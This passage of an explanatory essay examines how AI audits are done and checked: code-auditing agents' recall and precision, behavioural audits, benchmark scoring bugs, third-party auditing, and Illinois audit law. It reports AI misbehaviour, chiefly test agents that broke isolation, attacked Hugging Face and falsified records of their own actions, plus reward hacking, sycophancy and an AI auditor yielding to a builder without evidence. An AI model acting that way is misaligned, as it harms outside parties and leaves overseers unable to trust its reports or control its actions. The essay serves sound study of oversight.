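
Results differ widely between projects, which the averages don't show. The table shows six of the 20 projects, with results averaged over 14 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Precision here is the share of findings that matched a known bug.

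| Project | Purpose | Known bugs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sqlglot | Translates database queries | 512 | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| pdf.js | Displays PDF files | 247 | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| pypdf | Edits PDF files | 165 | 16.5% | 22.9% |
| hono | Web framework | 144 | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| pygments | Colours program code | 41 | 11.9% | 1.2% |
| liquidjs | Fills in page templates | 32 | 41.0% | 13.1% |

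Suppose a tester had tried the method only on liquidjs and then used it on sqlglot. A typical audit of sqlglot finds about 15 of the known bugs. Assuming a recall of 41%, the tester would estimate that there were about 37 bugs in total and about 22 left to find, when there were almost 500 left.

Chance doesn't explain these differences, because the models largely agreed on which projects were hard. The number of known bugs doesn't explain them either. Paina and colleagues don't identify a cause, so a tester can't yet look at a new project and predict how well an auditor will do on it. The overall average also depends on how the tester calculates it. Pooling all the bugs gives a mean recall of 12.6%, but averaging the 20 projects' figures gives about 18%, because a fifth of the bugs are in sqlglot.

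The researchers had already audited some of the projects and used the findings to tune the matching step. The models may also have seen some of the fixes during training, since the training data of at least seven of them extends into the 18 months. If that had helped, those models should have found bugs with early fixes more often than bugs with late fixes, but Paina and colleagues detected no such difference. The test can't rule out that seeing fixes helped three newer models, because their training cut-offs are unpublished.

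### How far the models found the same bugs

Paina and colleagues had one model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, audit everything five times. A single run found 15.9% of the known bugs on average, and the five runs together found 26.7%, the highest recall in the study. If each run had a 15.9% chance of finding any given bug, regardless of what the other runs found, five runs would have found about 58% (1 − 0.841^5). But the runs kept finding the same bugs, and all five missed nearly three quarters of the known ones.

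Other models tended to find the same bugs. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a known bug that Luna had missed in all of nine runs, and an 87% chance if Luna had found it in all nine. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, the chance would have been between 12% and 17% however often Luna had found the bug. So after several runs with one model, switching to another seems to add relatively few of the bugs that the first never reports. This fits the correlated errors on exam questions, but the evidence here comes from actual audits of whole projects.

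Pooling also has the drawback of producing many more findings. The five Muse Spark runs together produced 15,233 distinct findings, about twice as many as a single run, while catching some 265 additional known bugs.

New findings showed no sign of stopping. Luna's first five runs gave 5,689 distinct findings, and the next five raised that to 7,472. A model in which every finding is equally likely to appear would put the total at 7,577, only about a hundred more, but the best-fitting model has no upper limit. A program has a finite number of bugs, so if findings did continue without limit, nearly all the later ones would be false alarms. Ten runs can't show whether they would continue, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with estimates that assume a fixed total, such as Chao2's.

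### Real defects that nobody has fixed

In these file-by-file audits, at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a known bug. The rest may include real bugs that aren't on the list, so an unmatched finding isn't necessarily a false alarm.

Suppose the librarians fix the reminders and the loan period over the next year but never get round to the version number in the README, which is a small error. A tester who used their fixes as the list of known defects would credit the agent with two real findings out of four, so its precision would appear to be 50% instead of 75%.

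On PROBE the effect is much larger. Paina and colleagues estimate, from the rate at which maintainers were fixing the January bugs, that 5,200 to 5,900 of them would be fixed within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. If an auditor reported exactly those bugs, only 26% to 47% of its reports would match the 18-month list. Precision also depends on how active the maintainers are. Agents scored 0.6% on the cryptography library jose, but its list contains only three bugs.

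To learn how many findings were real, Paina and colleagues gave 100 findings from each of nine models to a panel of AI judges, which tried to demonstrate each bug by running the code. The panel confirmed 84% of the findings that weren't on the list. The rate was 89% to 95% for six of the models and 64% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark.

A human check suggests that these rates are somewhat too high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without knowing the panel's verdicts, confirming 103, rejecting 34 and remaining unsure about 43. The panel had confirmed 9 of the rejected findings and 35 of the unsure ones. The published agreement of 93% leaves out the unsure cases. The share of real findings in the sample is 57% if all the unsure cases are false alarms and 81% if they are all real. Even at 57%, the auditors are far more reliable than a precision of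 7% implies.

The list of known bugs contains mistakes. The researchers checked 100 entries by hand and rejected 12. If 12% of the whole list is wrong and no auditor matched any of the wrong entries, the best recall would rise only slightly, from 20.8% to about 24%.

The low recall is harder to explain away, and it matters more for the claim that an auditor found every important defect. Maintainers thought these bugs were worth fixing, and the best single audit missed about four in five. The agents also found a different mix of bugs from the one maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that fails to handle a kind of input it should support made up 7.7% of findings and 18.0% of fixes. This is a type of omission, and reviewers in the tests with planted errors also tended to miss omissions. Maintainers more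 often fixed bugs that appear only on a particular platform or when a person looks at the output, which an agent that mostly reads code is unlikely to notice.

The researchers estimate that, at maintainers' present pace, more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings would still be unfixed after ten years. Some of these may be trivial and others may be serious bugs that nobody had noticed, but the list doesn't show which are which.

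### What the auditor receives can change the result

Splitting the projects into groups of files and giving Luna better instructions raised its recall about eightfold, with the same model and the same projects. An audit of an AI model's behaviour can be just as sensitive to its set-up.

Anthropic's test with the three saboteurs used a tool called Petri. In Petri, one model (the auditor) invents a situation and plays both the user and the computer system, and a second model (the target) responds. A judge then reads the conversation and scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the target showed a given behaviour. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra material would help the auditor bring out three kinds of bad behaviour in coding agents.

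The clearest results concern reward hacking, which here means making a project's checks report success without doing the work. Some auditors could browse a real codebase for inspiration. Others could read transcripts of the target attempting programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Each figure below averages about 20 audits, and three judges scored each audit.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
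|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The auditor and the target are the same across the last row. A reader who saw only the 1.3 would conclude that Grok 4.5 almost never cheats, while the 9.1 alone would suggest that it cheats whenever it can. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so we have no known answer to compare them with and can't tell which is closer to the truth.

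The codebase lowered the scores in both pairs where they had room to fall. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the scores were already close to the minimum of 1, so those pairs provide little evidence about the codebase's effect.

Slater and colleagues gave these auditors transcripts, which they expected to help by revealing the target's habits, and the abstract of the paper that introduced the programming tasks. The abstract mentions tactics such as changing the tests. When they reran the audits with the abstract but no transcripts, the scores rose nearly as much. The auditors had apparently learned what to try from the abstract and gained little from their own target's transcripts.

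They then repeated the experiment with a second scenario, using another research group's reward-hacking instructions and library of codebases. The codebases again lowered the scores, this time in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts, still accompanied by the abstract, no longer raised them. A team that tested only the first scenario would have recommended transcripts because of a large, statistically significant effect that disappeared when the instructions described the same behaviour differently.

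Even the reduction in reward hacking depends partly on the scoring. When Slater and colleagues scored the same conversations with the other group's yes-or-no questions, the codebases still seemed to lower it, but the difference was no longer significant. A yes-or-no scale may be too coarse to detect the change.

It's also unclear whether a lower score means a worse audit. A codebase may tie the auditor to one project and keep it from inventing situations that would draw out the target's bad behaviour, so the audit misses it. Or the codebase may make the situation more realistic, so the target behaves as it would in real use. The lower score would then be more accurate. In the two pairs where the codebase lowered the scores, the judges rated the situations as more realistic, which fits the second explanation. But the three judges agreed very little on realism, so this is weak evidence.

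For the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, neither kind of material had a consistent effect. With a codebase, GPT-5.6 elicited less sycophancy from DeepSeek (4.1 instead of 5.7) and more from Grok (5.0 instead of 3.4). Slater and colleagues suggest piloting such audits with several auditor models, and the results in their table support this.

### Five ways an audit's own code can produce its conclusion

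Slater and colleagues changed the set-up on purpose and recorded what they changed. A mistake in the audit's code can alter the result just as much without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) document the mistakes they found in their own work. To check whether five safety benchmarks measure what they should, they altered the questions and looked at how the answers of two small open models changed. Harmless alterations, such as relabelling the answer options, shouldn't affect the score much.

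On two of the benchmarks, the models never received the new labels. The code wrote them to a field that the scoring program didn't read, so every "altered" prompt was identical to the original. The score didn't change, so the benchmark looked robust. A check had missed this because it compared the prompts in an older part of the code, where the labels did change. Planted defects can fail in the same way. If a tester puts an error in one copy of `loans.py` and the agent reads another, the tester will record a miss for a defect that the agent never saw.

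In another case, the fault was in the program that extracted answers from the models' text. It recognised an answer in only 44% of one model's responses and counted the rest as wrong, so an alteration that changed the model's phrasing could change its score even if its answers stayed the same.

A scoring program can also depart from the benchmark's own rules. CrowS-Pairs gives a model two sentences and tests whether it prefers the one with a stereotype. The scoring code marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 99% looked like excellent fairness but meant the model nearly always preferred the stereotyped sentence.

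The fourth failure concerns error bars. Each altered question is paired with its original, and a calculation that resamples the two separately ignores that pairing, so its margin of error doesn't fit the difference between them. Li and colleagues have less evidence for this failure because they removed the faulty calculation before they could run a direct comparison.

The last failure comes from reading one number the same way for every benchmark. On two of the five, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, a good model should change its answer when the meaning of the question changes. But on BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the question names a different group of people. Qwen 2.5's answers on BBQ didn't change at all, which could mean the model is fair or the test doesn't work on it. It scored 34% on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing.

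One of the scoring faults arose while Li and colleagues were repairing the relabelling. The new code looked for the answer among the model's 50 most likely next words and used a default when the answer wasn't there, which was usually the case. This made the model seem perfectly stable under harmless changes. The final scores looked plausible, so the team discovered the fault only by reading the raw probabilities.

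Li and colleagues are one team reporting on one project, and they say that nobody has tested how common such failures are elsewhere. Their rules required six checks before a verdict, and two weren't finished, so they withheld a verdict on all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The cases do prove that an audit can report "no problem" because it tested nothing.

### What to give a replicator

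Anyone who wants to repeat an audit needs the full prompts. Slater and colleagues print theirs, including one that names the wrong paper as the source of a benchmark. They noticed the error only after collecting the data. Because the prompt is public, readers can judge whether it mattered.

Naming the model isn't enough to make an audit repeatable either. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to report the version, the configuration and the date of the run. The date helps because a company can change a hosted model without renaming it. The settings can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Luna found 5.3% of PROBE's known bugs at low reasoning effort and 17.3% at the highest setting tested, so a report that gives only the model's name omits a setting that can change recall threefold. Anyone repeating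 the audit also needs to know which files, tools and background documents the auditor received, and how the tester divided the work between sessions.

The scoring rules should state what counts as a match, who or what decides, and how the tester treats real findings that aren't on the list. Without these rules, one team could report a precision of 7% and another 84% for much the same findings.

Raw records let others check an audit. Slater and colleagues could score their second set of audits in two ways because they had kept the conversations. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for 15 kinds of failure in each of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. It sometimes found that a failure had occurred but couldn't estimate the effect, because nobody could reconstruct the original configuration without such records.

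*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format in which auditors state each main claim and its justification. Li and colleagues would add a history of the audit's own errors. For each error, the auditor would record how it was found, whether a fix had introduced it, what wrong result a reader would have seen, and how much the correction changed the number. They think an entry can't be audited without the last two.

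## Checks by outside organisations

Good records let an outsider repeat an audit, but the developer usually decides who sees them. Suppose a software company is selling a library its reminder program. The company's auditing agent finds that nothing caps the fines, but the company leaves this out of its report because a repair would delay the sale. If the company runs a second model, it may also find the missing cap, and the company can leave the finding out again.

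An outside organisation could publish the finding. Its interests differ from the company's, and if its contract allows, it can open files that the company would have skipped. It can be useful even if it finds fewer defects than the company does. Suppose the company finds 80% of the important defects but discloses only half of those, so customers hear about 40%. If a second model helped the company find 90%, and it still disclosed half, customers would hear about 45%. If an outsider instead found only 40% of the important defects, independently of what the company disclosed, and published them all, customers would hear about 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%.

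That calculation assumes an outsider who publishes everything. An outsider who hopes the company will hire it again may not.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an outside firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reported the readings to the regulator.

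Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing false reports. Plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Duflo and colleagues therefore infer that, despite these rules, auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

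The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves came back unannounced and re-measured a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

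Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits reported a reading below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points (about 80%) less likely to make such a false report, and the plants cut their pollution, the dirtiest ones most of all.

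In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' reports across the two groups and found that they reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them and somebody checked their readings. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed half got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if some of their readings were re-measured. If auditors were paid more but not checked, plants could still bribe them. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

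Re-measuring a random fifth of the readings makes repeated cheating risky. An auditor who falsifies ten readings has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of them will be re-measured.

The Gujarat experiment shows that how auditors are chosen and paid can make reports inaccurate even when they are easy to get right, but it provides no evidence that independent auditors find more of the defects that are hard to see. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the pollution in a water sample, so the Gujarat auditors could have reported the truth if they had wanted to. An AI auditor that overlooks the library's uncapped fines, however, may be honest. Re-auditing a random sample of the files that an auditor declared clean would expose an auditor that hadn't looked, but not a defect that both auditors tend to miss.

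### How a builder can change an auditor's mind

A language model working as an auditor can't lose a contract, but a builder may still be able to persuade it to drop an objection. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a test of this with 150 invented cases about purchasing, access to computer systems and what to disclose about a model. In each case, one AI system had made a decision on evidence that didn't quite meet the stated policy. An AI auditor gave a private first verdict. In most cases the first system then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

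In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected to a decision and then declared it compliant, usually with caveats, despite receiving no new evidence. This fell to 4% when the auditor was also told to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence. When the first system couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions.

With only 25 cases, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no failures if the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%. The cases were also designed to be borderline, and some people might consider approval with a caveat reasonable in a few of them. Still, the result fits the concern that a reviewer who sees the builder's reasoning may adopt it.

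The essay proposes that after an auditor has said a requirement isn't met, it may approve the work only if the builder supplies evidence that the requirement is met, or if the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. The author admits this is rigid because a good argument can legitimately change someone's mind without new facts. An easier safeguard would be to keep the first verdict and publish it with the final one. An outside organisation is better placed to insist on that than an agent whose records belong to the builder.

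### Two competitors test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now old, so the exercise is mainly useful for its design.

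OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models through the API available to any paying programmer. Each company switched off some of the safety filters that run outside its own models, because they would have blocked the other's tests. Anthropic had to leave out tests that require reading a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning in its report. Neither company had access to the other's training data.

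In its broadest test, Anthropic used its auditing agent to look for unspecified problems in many conversations. About 250 starting instructions produced roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model then scored them, nearly always without information on which model it was judging. Anthropic found none of the models from either company severely misaligned. o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests more readily than expected, often after little persuasion. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, and in the worst cases models encouraged users who seemed delusional. Such encouragement was especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.

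OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safety training, although in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements.

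It's harder to tell how much of this the developers already knew. OpenAI wrote that it had found similar results internally for its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. It did not contest the results on misuse and sycophancy, but described improvements in GPT-5, which it had released in the meantime. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's tests had helped it learn about limitations of its own models. In these statements, neither company named a fault it had missed. Each could have settled this by sealing a list of the faults it knew of in its own models before the exchange. It would then have been easy to count the faults that only the outsider reported.

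OpenAI saw a benefit in letting another organisation decide what to examine, because that organisation tested subjects OpenAI might not have chosen, such as whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders or drifts into spiritual language.

The choice of tests can also favour the tester's own models or count against them. To test how Claude handled conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed messages from people who had looked for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. That test could have missed a weakness found only in Claude. Anthropic had similarly designed some of its scenarios around known problems with Claude.

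Anthropic also had trouble operating OpenAI's models. It described tools to them in plain text, in a format developed for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations, which Anthropic attributes almost entirely to its set-up. Anthropic's two auditing agents gave different results for o3. The model did better than the Claude 4 models on many measures in the broad test, but no better when the second agent looked for harmful answers.

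As competitors, the two companies had some reason to look hard for each other's faults, but they also had reason to be polite, since each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and both advised readers against drawing precise comparisons. Bowman and colleagues say they are "uncertain about both their precision and their recall", so the reports can't support a claim that few other faults remain.

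### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and three outside investigators published separate findings on 26 August, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators' report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

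The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigation was limited to events between 26 June and 13 July. It did not cover whether such behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

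The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators objected that the data had gaps. OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These included the transcripts of the agents that had used a particular message board during the period, whether or not those agents showed signs of the intrusion. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

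The investigators then checked how complete their set of transcripts was. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in the transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. These estimates are a kind of recall for the evidence. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether the investigators had seen most of the incident or only the part that OpenAI's first search had picked out.

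METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how their test was scored rather than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

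The investigators reached these conclusions themselves and didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. But OpenAI's report drew partly on their work, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. Checking OpenAI's claims was also outside the scope of their investigation.

### Where METR's independence ran out

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough investigation should let outsiders run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the outside investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke at some length with nine researchers, but they couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't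 use it either.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. One of these analysing agents overlooked a large amount of data for an early figure. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but doubts that it would have noticed.

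The analysing agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of this output by hand. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have read everything in six days. The investigators could have estimated how much the agents missed by writing a deception into each of several transcripts and hiding these among the real ones, but this would have taken time from a very short visit.

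OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the investigators' private report to OpenAI, and it suggested changes to emphasis and tone. The investigators could describe these terms, however, and had agreed on a useful safeguard, which was a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without an agreed description in the text. The statement says that OpenAI had not.

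METR also acknowledges a pressure unrelated to fees. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill for future access is in a somewhat similar position to the Gujarat firms that needed their contracts renewed.

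The report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One commenter praised the investigators' work but argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had control over the text. Another objected to the narrow scope and to using one of the models involved as the analyst. A third replied that OpenAI had at least invited the team back twice when the first set of data proved too small.

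The critics are right that OpenAI could have ended the arrangement or refused more data. Still, the published report criticises OpenAI's model as an analyst and lists what the investigators couldn't see. The same week, one of them published a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the incident "a major warning shot". So the investigators had real freedom to interpret what they had seen, but much less say in what they looked at.

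### What Illinois will require

METR had access because OpenAI allowed it. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers covered by SB 315 to hire an outside auditor every year. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, and it became the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the comparable laws in California and New York don't require such audits.

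The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the signed Act, requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Each developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the legal requirements, which include following its own framework.

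The audit is therefore mainly a check on the company's conduct. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, and the developer runs the test, records the result and takes the promised precautions. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer complied even if the test was too weak to reveal what the model knows. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, so it may notice a poor test, but the bill doesn't require it to look for dangerous behaviour in the model itself.

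The same four questions can be asked of the Illinois audit and the two earlier checks.

| May the outsider... | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | METR at OpenAI, 2026 | Illinois bill, engrossed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose what to examine? | Yes, among public models | Within seven agreed questions and fixed dates | The law sets the subject; the auditor must describe its method |
| plant defects? | Not part of the exercise | Not part of the investigation | Not mentioned |
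| rerun the developer's own audit? | Each company ran its own tests | OpenAI's investigation was out of scope | Not mentioned |
| publish? | Yes, after exchanging results | Yes, subject to redactions by OpenAI | The developer publishes the report, with redactions |

Unlike METR, an Illinois auditor would have a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor might use this right to demand the records it needs to repeat a test. The developer may limit the auditor's notes and copies, impose confidentiality, and require it to read sensitive material on the premises.

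The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove only trade secrets, information that would endanger security or public safety, and information that other laws protect, and must explain the removals as far as it can. A finding that the company broke its own rules would probably reach the public, though in a document that the company has edited. The bill gives the auditor no separate right to publish.

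The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The bill forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same ban on financial interests in the signed Act. But an auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year. The bill's audit provisions don't include random assignment, central payment or re-checks of a sample of the auditor's conclusions. They also don't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, although Gujarat's old system had such a limit.

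The comparison is somewhat unfair to Illinois. Gujarat's regulator barely used the audit reports because it assumed they were unreliable. The plants were also numerous and mostly obscure, whereas a handful of famous AI companies will attract far more scrutiny from journalists and rivals. Illinois can also punish violations, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million, so publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

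### When an insider is the better auditor

One can reasonably argue for leaving most of the auditing to the developer, whose staff know how the system works, can run a model that outsiders can't, and can keep looking for months. Until their third visit, the investigators at OpenAI thought a recurring name in the agents' messages was the label for a phase of a project. It was the name of an agent, which an insider might have known on the first day. Anthropic's difficulties with the tool format are a similar case.

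An outside organisation that is short of time is also likely to use the developer's tools, as METR did. An outside firm that ran the developer's auditing agent with the developer's checklist might add little beyond its endorsement.

Access also creates security risks. For METR's analysis, OpenAI provided a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters against misuse in hacking, along with transcripts that contained details of a real attack. Each additional organisation that holds such material increases the risk of a leak. Having outsiders work on the company's premises reduces that risk but gives the company more control over their time and notes. Anthropic expects direct exchanges with competitors to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much organising. It thinks publishing its tests for anyone to use is a more practical way to get outside scrutiny.

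These are good arguments against having an outsider repeat the whole audit, but weaker ones against spot checks. In Gujarat, spot checks combined with the other reforms were enough to change how auditors reported. Suppose a developer's agent has declared several hundred groups of files free of important defects. An outside organisation picks 59 groups at random, without telling the developer in advance, and audits them with its own method. If it finds no important defects, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the groups contain one that its method would detect.

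An outside organisation checking an AI auditor would need the right to choose the sample itself and to publish a bad result. It would also have to plant some defects, since an auditor that never finds any would pass every group.
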